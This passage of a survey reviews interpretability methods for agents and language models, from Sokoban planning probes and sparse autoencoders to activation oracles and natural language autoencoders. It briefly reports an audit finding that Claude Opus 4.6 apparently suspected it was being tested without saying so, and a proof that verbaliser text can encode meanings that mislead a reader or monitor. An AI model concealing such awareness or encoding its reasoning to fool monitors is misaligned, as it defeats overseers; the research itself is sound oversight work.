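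As with disturbed inputs, we need to compare the edit with a random one, here using a random vector of equal length. We also need to check that the behaviour changes as we would expect from the concept. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations. However, the test had no random directions for comparison, and it measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. It is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the representations, although the evidence that they can be decoded is good.

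Failed edits are also hard to interpret. The network may store the same information elsewhere, or the edit may have been too small, or so large that it produced activations that never occur in normal operation.

### A puzzle that rewards planning

The best-studied case is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's architecture, called DRC, in 2019. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead. It still rivals agents that have both, and it solves more puzzles with a few extra steps of computation before it moves.

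The network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer's memory consists of 32 grids, called channels, with the same layout as the board, so every square has its own 32 numbers in each layer.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether this agent plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They probed for two concepts, each giving every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never). The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the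 game was over.

The probes predicted both concepts far better from the network's memory than from the board. A probe with 160 parameters, given only the 32 numbers for one square, did almost as well as one also given the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares. The network therefore stores information about what will happen on a square at that square's position in its memory. This supports the claim that the concepts can be decoded from the network's memory, but it doesn't yet show that the network has a plan, since a network that only reacted to the current board might still carry enough information for a probe to predict its later moves.

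Bush and colleagues then looked at how the decoded arrows changed over time. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans steadily became more like what it eventually did. In some puzzles, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, they grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The researchers picked out these examples, so they are more useful for suggesting what algorithm the agent uses than for confirming it.

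### Writing a plan into the network

For the claim of use, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In one set of puzzles, the two routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were for a box. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for vectors from trained probes and for random vectors of similar length:

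| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors did much better than the random vectors in every layer. But for the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five attempts, so some of them must have worked quite often. Without this comparison, the 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer would look more impressive than it is.

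The edit affected more than one move. Bush and colleagues stopped adding the direction vector once the agent had stepped onto the square, or pushed the box off it, and the agent found the rest of the long route itself. In the examples they show, the decoded arrows on unedited squares also changed to fit the new route. We would expect this if the agent plans with these representations, and it is hard to explain if the arrows are a by-product of decisions made elsewhere. The representations also developed during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation, although this is only a correlation.

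The researchers reflected and rotated 25 simple puzzles of each kind to make 200. Each puzzle offered a workable alternative to the agent's preferred route.

### Fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a network of the same design on much harder puzzles. They call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model can predict the agent's future actions from its current activations, and if changing those activations changes the actions to match. Their probe for the boxes' directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

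To test for use, they made the smallest edit that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

where h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights. If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future, as an F1 score (100 would be perfect), and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended:

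| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The agent tends to resist edits that would get a box stuck, so the best-case measure counts a success if any alternative direction worked without making the puzzle unsolvable.

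The probe for the next box was a better predictor than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits with it worked less often. The evidence that the network uses a concept is strong only for the boxes' directions. The result for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the success rates above 90 per cent that Bush and colleagues found. This may be because Bush and colleagues edited several squares along a route, in puzzles with a good alternative, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network's information about the other squares still contradicted the edit. When they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

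They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push. Its decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster while it is circling than at other times, so an observer would be wrong to take the circling for confusion.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed. The number of extra steps a puzzle required also did not correlate with the work a standard search algorithm needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

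### How the network builds the plan

Neither study established how the plan gets into the network's memory. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answer much of that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels and found many that can be read without a probe. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will go right. They call 59 of the channels path channels because these hold the future routes of the boxes and the agent.

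To check this, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the path channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing along the probes' directions. The success rates were 86.3 per cent against 82.5 for boxes, and 53.2 against 20.7 for the agent. The probes did worse because they were trained to predict the plan, and so also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with it.

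The network fills these channels with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, so that a square's new value depends on its neighbours' old values. Take a row of five squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The finished plan needs high values in the "push right" channel on squares 1 to 4. In simplified form, the network produces them as follows:

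1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the channel on square 1, at the box, and on square 4, next to the target.
2. A forward kernel extends the activity from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel extends it from square 4 to square 3, where the two halves meet.
3. If a route has to turn, other kernels pass the activity to a channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so the network mostly turns only when it can't go straight on.
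4. A wall produces negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
5. If two directions are active on the same square, each reduces the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested this account's predictions by changing the network's weights. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" compete, and both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which helps the network hold longer routes together. The agent then solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four other networks they trained separately.

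This is good evidence for a claim about mechanism, and it changes the answer to the question about search. The network does hold competing routes and keep one of them. But the strength of a route's activity doesn't measure how much reward the route would bring. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, yet longer routes are no less active. The network tends to keep short routes because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Saying that the agent chose a route because it expected more reward from it would therefore usually predict its behaviour correctly but misdescribe the mechanism.

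The researchers describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5 per cent drop shows that the channels outside the plan also matter. They only suppose that the network estimates the value of a state by counting active squares in the path channels. Sokoban also makes the network easier to interpret, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

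### Information that a planner cannot use

Some agents have an explicit planner that works on a learned representation. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent. To plan, such an agent predicts the latent that each of many action sequences would lead to, then chooses the sequence whose final latent has the smallest straight-line distance to the goal's latent.

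A latent can contain all the information the planner needs and still lead it to choose the worse plan. Suppose the cleaning robot's latent has two numbers, its distance from the exit in metres and the brightness of the walls, and that the goal is (0, 0). One plan would leave the robot one metre from the exit in a bright corridor, at (1, 5). Another would leave it three metres away in a dark one, at (3, 0). A probe can read both distances from the exit exactly from the first number. But the planner uses the straight-line distance from each latent to the goal, which is √26, or about 5.1, for the first plan and 3 for the second, so it chooses the second plan even though that leaves the robot farther from the exit.

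Wang and colleagues trained several versions of one world model and tested them on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position. Probes for the state, the action and the action needed to reach the goal had R² scores that differed by at most 0.03 between versions. Success at the task ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent, a difference that the probe scores alone would not have revealed.

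The researchers also measured how closely the planner's distances ranked 64 random plans in the order of their real outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the original model. Also training the model to infer the action from two successive latents raised the correlation to 0.42 and success to 64.0 per cent. A further training objective, predicting the action that leads towards a given goal, raised success to 92.7 per cent, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.41. How the latent arranges plans therefore seems to explain part of the difference in success, but agreement on random plans can't explain the last and largest improvement.

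### Beliefs and goals in language-model agents

Probes can also help determine whether an agent failed because it was wrong about its surroundings or because it did not act on accurate information. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its behaviour alone gave ambiguous evidence about its goals. For example, in grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key 17 per cent of the time.

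A probe with one hidden layer, applied to the activations from just before the model began to reason, classified the squares of 11 × 11 grids with 75.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually showed the agent and the goal in their true positions, but also in neighbouring squares.

Arghal and colleagues then judged the model's moves against its decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9 per cent of its mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. This is plausible, but the second figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes would count as optimal by chance even on a wrong map. About 87 per cent of the model's moves were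 also optimal on the real grid, a better fit than to the decoded map. The fit to the decoded map improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but extra positions make the test easier to pass whatever the model represents.

They also decoded the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to output all ten at once, so it could not use its earlier answers to work out later ones. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Accuracy for all of the first five moves together was low, at best 7.3 per cent, using activations from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. A larger decoder did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoders weren't solving the maze themselves.

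The results above all concern what can be decoded from activations. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions their probes had read, the model's choice of action did not change. It changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the map tokens or just before the answer.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's actions depart from its beliefs. They decode a probability for each possible state and estimate from the model's choices how much it values each state. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best single action given those beliefs and the action the model took.

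Suppose a probe on the cleaning robot gives an 80 per cent chance that there is dirt on the left. Turning left is worth 1.4 if there is dirt and 0.9 if there isn't, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.3. If the robot turns right, which is worth 1.0, it loses 0.3 in expected value. Knowing for certain whether there was dirt would add only another 0.02, so almost all of the loss comes from not acting on the belief.

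Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its decoded beliefs was 0.467 when the researchers forced it to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The gap narrowed even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probe's accuracy in locating the agent fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent on states it had not seen in training. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

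However, the size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which are poor. They predicted the model's choice among four actions only 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning, barely better than chance, and 45.2 per cent afterwards. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the estimates improved. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

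A probe on the activations at the last few tokens of the model's reasoning measured fairly well how decided the model was. Yet pushing those activations towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing them with activations from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Adding one sentence to the written reasoning, saying that the runner-up action was correct, was far more effective. It switched the model's choice every time when the action the model was about to choose had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. The failed edits don't support the claim that the model uses the information the probe detected, though they don't prove that the model ignores it.

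### Finding concepts without choosing them first

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders find candidate concepts automatically. They address superposition, which arises when a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, a network with two units could store dirt as (1, 0), a locked exit as (0, 1) and a staircase as (−0.7, −0.7). Each of these three directions has a single meaning, but neither unit does, because both also respond to the staircase.

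A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions dⱼ, called features, and tries to rebuild each list of activations x from a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant and zⱼ, which is never negative, is the strength of feature j. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training requires no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

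Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape, and the agent is told only whether each move was accepted. It tends to try one rule and switch to the other if the move is rejected. One feature was active when the agent opened a game by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was testing one of the two rules.

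Together, the features that were each at least 80 per cent reliable for some bucket covered every decision that used that bucket, but as a group they were right only 51 per cent of the time because each added its own false alarms. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's choices, so it is less surprising that its features match those choices. They did not edit any features, so their results support only claims about decoding.

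### Features in robot policies

Two studies edited features in robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. These policies learn mainly from demonstrations rather than reward, but the same methods would apply to a reinforcement learning agent. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) first replaced a policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In one layer of a policy called OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero, so the missing 0.1 per cent evidently mattered. Another policy, π0.5, was hardly affected. To edit a feature safely, Jin and colleagues therefore add to the original activations only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction, which preserves whatever the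 autoencoder missed.

Jin and colleagues then switched off individual features in OpenVLA that changed at key moments of a task, such as a grasp. This lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, while switching off random features had almost no effect. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, switching off almost any highly ranked feature reduced success to near zero. They interpret this as general sensitivity rather than as evidence that the features represent particular events. If switching off a feature makes the robot fail, the robot may need that feature for everything it does.

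Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for naming features in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They choose a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active, and keeps it only if this still holds in new runs. For concepts about movement, they also hold the feature at a high value while the robot works. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 concepts, and random features of equal strength did not have this effect. For those 12 concepts, there is good evidence that the concept can be decoded from the feature and that the network uses the feature to choose its actions.

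Ahmed and colleagues use the named features to explain failures. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, their program reports that the decision to close came too early. The program chooses which features to report by how much each contributed to the score of an alarm, a separate linear model trained to tell failing runs from successful ones. The contributions add up exactly to that score, so they explain the alarm faithfully. Finding out whether the same features caused the robot to fail would require correcting them during a failing run to see whether the robot recovers.

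### Whether the features belong to the network

An autoencoder can produce features that look meaningful without finding the ones the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. This bias is worrying for anyone investigating an agent's failures, because the features that matter may be rare.

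They then trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed part of each autoencoder at random values. In one version, the directions were random and could not change. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts when a feature is active, 0.69 against 0.72 for reading concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing a model's output by editing features. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will lie close to a given concept by chance.

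The tests used to evaluate sparse autoencoders are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six measures from a standard suite. Two of them test whether removing features affects only the intended concept. Their scores could fall the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin advises against using either. The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable one was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

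These results come from language models and artificial data, so they don't refute the findings on robots. Ahmed and colleagues also compared their features with single units and random directions in the same policy, and none of those had a name that still fit in new runs. A stricter comparison would train an autoencoder with fixed random directions on the same activations, name its features by the same rule and hold them at high values in the same way. If those features also moved the arm as their names predicted, an engineer could still use them to steer the robot, but they would not be evidence that the policy divides its computation into those concepts.

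## Explanations in words

"It turned left because there was dirt in the passage" is easier to understand than a belief map or a list of features, but the sentence could have come from four sources. A program might have learned it from people's explanations of similar moves. A language model might have written it after reading a record of the robot's actions, or after reading the activations in the robot's network. If a language model controls the robot, the sentence might be part of the reasoning the model wrote before the robot turned. The wording could be the same in all four cases, so it can't show whether the sentence is true of the robot. That depends on how the words are connected to the policy, and sometimes the connection is very weak.

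### Words borrowed from people

Researchers build a program that rationalises by collecting explanations from people and training a network to produce a similar sentence for a given state and action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues count Upol Ehsan and colleagues' work on "automated rationale generation" (2019) among the methods that need large collections of human-written explanations.

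A program trained on people's explanations takes the robot's actions as input, but nothing in its training depends on why the policy chose them. If people usually say they went left for the dirt, the program will give dirt as the reason whether the robot plans, uses a table, or responds only to the colour of the wall. More data won't fix this, because it only makes the sentences more like what a person would say. These rationalisations can serve as commentary for spectators, but a developer can't use them to find a fault in the network.

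### A language model that reads a record of behaviour

Zhang and colleagues fit a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour, as a surrogate for its policy, and find the path through the tree that leads to the action in question. They then give a language model this path, a description of the environment and a few examples, and ask it for an explanation. The explanation can be wrong if the tree differs from the policy or if the language model departs from the path.

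The researchers tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The policies were handwritten rules, so the researchers knew each agent's real strategy. One engineer explored every room before clearing anything, while another cleared rubble as soon as it found some. In states where both would make the same move, explanations based on the tree identified the exploring engineer's strategy 90 per cent of the time. Explanations based on a plain list of states and actions, or on no record at all, never did. The language model, GPT-4, defaulted to the assumption that an engineer on a rescue mission would go for the rubble. Without a strong enough link to the agent, its explanations described what an agent would sensibly do, much as a rationalisation does.

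Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with tree-based explanations than with none, and 14 times higher than with list-based ones, which suggests that the list-based explanations were worse than no explanation. Yet participants did not significantly prefer the tree-based ones. Some noticed that a list-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so it isn't safe to rely on readers to catch the errors.

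### Testing each claim on the policy

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, try to catch the errors before anyone reads them. In their method, Faithful Agentic XAI or FAX (XAI stands for explainable AI), a language model answers questions about an agent with the help of four tools. SHAP supplies attributions and HIGHLIGHTS supplies a summary of important moments. The other two tools run the policy on altered states. State Editing makes any edit the language model requests and returns the policy's action, while MACE searches for a small edit that changes the action. The procedure has five steps:

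1. The language model chooses tools, reads their output and drafts an answer.
2. It splits the draft into claims that are specific enough to test and notes the evidence for each.
3. For each claim that rests on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or its own general knowledge, it plans up to three tests that could prove the claim wrong. Only State Editing and MACE can serve as tests.
4. It runs the tests and marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
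5. It writes a final answer that keeps the corroborated claims, removes or rewrites the refuted ones, and leaves out or hedges the rest.

For example, a draft explanation might be that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The language model can test this by removing the iron from the state and running the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the explanation is wrong.

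Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of questions about agents in Crafter, an open-world game in which agents gather materials, make tools and deal with monsters. They trained three deep Q-networks with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios consists of a policy, a state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent did something, 11 ask what it would do if something changed, 10 ask what would make it act differently, and 10 ask about its plans. Knowing how people play Crafter isn't enough to answer them, because two of the policies may take the same action in the same state for different reasons.

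To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions, each consisting of an edit to the state and the action the agent should then take. The researchers run the policy on the edited states, and the score is the share of predictions that come true. Language models also rated how fluent each explanation was:

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |
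| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with free use of the tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The best baseline was the raw output, which was hard to read, and every baseline that produced fluent prose scored lower. When Kim and colleagues compared FAX with general reflection on identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Reflection barely changed the score, so a second look at the draft does not explain the improvement. They did not test a version that made as many extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the gain could come from the queries alone. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests.

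### What the score of 0.46 measures

A score of 0.46 means that only 46 per cent of the predictions a language model drew from the explanation came true, in states close to the one in question. It does not measure how many of the explanation's statements were true. The policy's behaviour determines whether a prediction is correct, which is an advantage over asking a language model whether the explanation sounds right.

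Each explanation also, in effect, determines which predictions are used to test it. An explanation that makes a few simple claims leads to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX may benefit from this, because its answers can include the results of edits it has already tried, and the scoring model may test the same edits again. In a separate test on ordinary classifiers, Kim and colleagues reduced the credit for predictions that repeat an edit stated in the explanation, but on Crafter they gave every correct prediction full credit.

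The score measures behaviour, so it can't distinguish the robot that plans from the robot that uses a table. It also doesn't show whether people understand the agent better, because the study had no human participants.

The classifier test shows why the choice of policies matters. The classifiers predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A random explanation would score 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, and a language model with no access to the classifiers scored slightly higher, at 0.74, because general knowledge is a good guide to what an ordinary classifier does. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell, while FAX scored 0.71.

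The tests can also wrongly reject a claim when an action has two sufficient causes. For the robot with both a camera and a dirt sensor, FAX would reject the claim about each one in turn, and the final answer might mention neither unless the language model proposes removing both readings at once.

### Asking questions about activations

FAX needs only the policy's outputs. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, which could in principle reveal something that the behaviour doesn't. One kind is the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed to answer questions about a target model. It works as follows:

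1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Early in the oracle's own computation, add the recorded activation v to the oracle's activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

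4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling keeps the oracle's input in a range it can handle, whatever the size of the recorded activation.

The oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. It learns from about a million examples with known answers: questions about the target model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. These examples train the oracle to base its words on the activations, but nothing checks its answer to a new question.

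Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. This is strong evidence that oracles can extract information that appears nowhere in the text, although the answer was wrong about four times in five.

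### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, learns without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser, AV, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor, AR, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both to reduce the average reconstruction error, which Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives as

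L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. For h = (0.6, 0.8) and a rebuilt activation of (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96, so the error is 0.08. Researchers usually report the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions capture. According to Munigety, this share is 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs on large models. Munigety also reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

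Both methods were built for language models. The oracle and the two halves of an NLA start as copies of the model they describe, so they already share its internal format and can write English. A cleaning robot's network can't write. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained adapter to pass activations from one language model to a different one, so a similar link to a robot's network seems possible. But the adapter learns by reproducing the text the first model was reading. A camera image has no such text, so someone would have to write descriptions, which brings back the problem of words borrowed from people. If a language model controls the agent, both methods apply directly.

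### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

The design of an NLA suggests an argument for trusting what it writes:

1. The reconstructor receives only the text.
2. It rebuilds the activation accurately.
3. The text must therefore contain the information in the activation.
4. So what the text says about the model is true.

Accurate reconstruction does not show that an NLA's text is true. An NLA for the robot could write "clean" whenever the activation encodes dirt and "dirt" whenever it encodes a clean passage. If the reconstructor also swaps the meanings of the two words, it will rebuild every activation perfectly, even though a person who reads the text will be wrong every time.

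Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a proof. Let σ be any reversible rewriting of texts. Change the verbaliser so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes σ before it starts. Then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

so every reconstruction is the same as before, although a reader now sees different claims. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

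Real NLAs start from models that use ordinary English, so they are arguably unlikely to swap the meanings of words. The proof allows for this, since better reconstruction could still tend to go with truer text in practice. Denamganaï also looked for private codes by giving one NLA's descriptions to another NLA's reconstructor, which had never trained with the first NLA's verbaliser. For one of the two NLAs tested, the outside reconstructor was as good as the NLA's own at telling true accounts from false ones. For the other, it did worse on some tests. But neither NLA's text helped much with this task, so a private code can't be the main problem.

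The more ordinary problem is that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still get the details wrong. Training compares each reconstruction with a single target and doesn't test whether the text rules out a similar but false account. Even a reconstruction that captures 80 per cent of the variation may miss the detail that matters, and the robot policy OpenVLA failed even with a nearly perfect reconstruction.

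*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that text can support reconstruction even when it is useless to a reader. In its experiment, an NLA started with implausible descriptions, such as that a baking recipe was a text about dogs. Denamganaï reports that after training, this NLA captured 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 70 per cent for a standard NLA, but only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the standard NLA's. The post avoids calling the implausible claims false, because an odd description might conceivably be true of the underlying computation.

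### Telling a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï measured what a reader can learn from the text of NLAs for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, the test offered a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two of its claims, for instance from trademark to copyright. A language model read the NLA's description and chose the account that fitted best. To allow for clues in the accounts themselves, Denamganaï repeated the test with the description of another conversation and calculated

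gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

where the score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. A score of 0.615 against 0.56 gives a gain of 12 per cent.

Qwen's gain was roughly that, and Gemma's was about 25 per cent, while a language model that read the conversation itself gained 92 to 100 per cent. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's descriptions did much better, gaining 58 to 74 per cent. The descriptions therefore convey which conversation the model was reading, but few of the details. An activation oracle gained 19 per cent, no better than Gemma's NLA. However, Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text.", and oracles may do better with specific questions.

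Readers can tell what a conversation was about by reading it, without an NLA. The harder test was whether they could tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which they can't determine from the conversation alone. A linear probe could detect this in the activations. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little about the hint's effect from them or from the oracle's text.

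### Invented details, false confidence and blind spots

Munigety summarises Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own findings on false claims in NLA descriptions. Claims that contradict the source text do not become less frequent with training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more reliable than those that appear once. An auditor can use these patterns to decide which claims to check first, but auditors often consult the descriptions for the specific claims, which are less reliable.

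In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a verbaliser might give the wrong date or host for a sentence about an awards ceremony. Their method rebuilds the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions from that text alone, so a user can see what was recovered before any question was asked. With activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.62 out of 1 on questions about details, compared with 0.47 for an activation oracle. But 28 per cent of the rebuilt texts were highly repetitive.

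An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method. One oracle gave its confidence as 100 per cent almost every time, but was right in only 22 per cent of cases. Another gave higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong.

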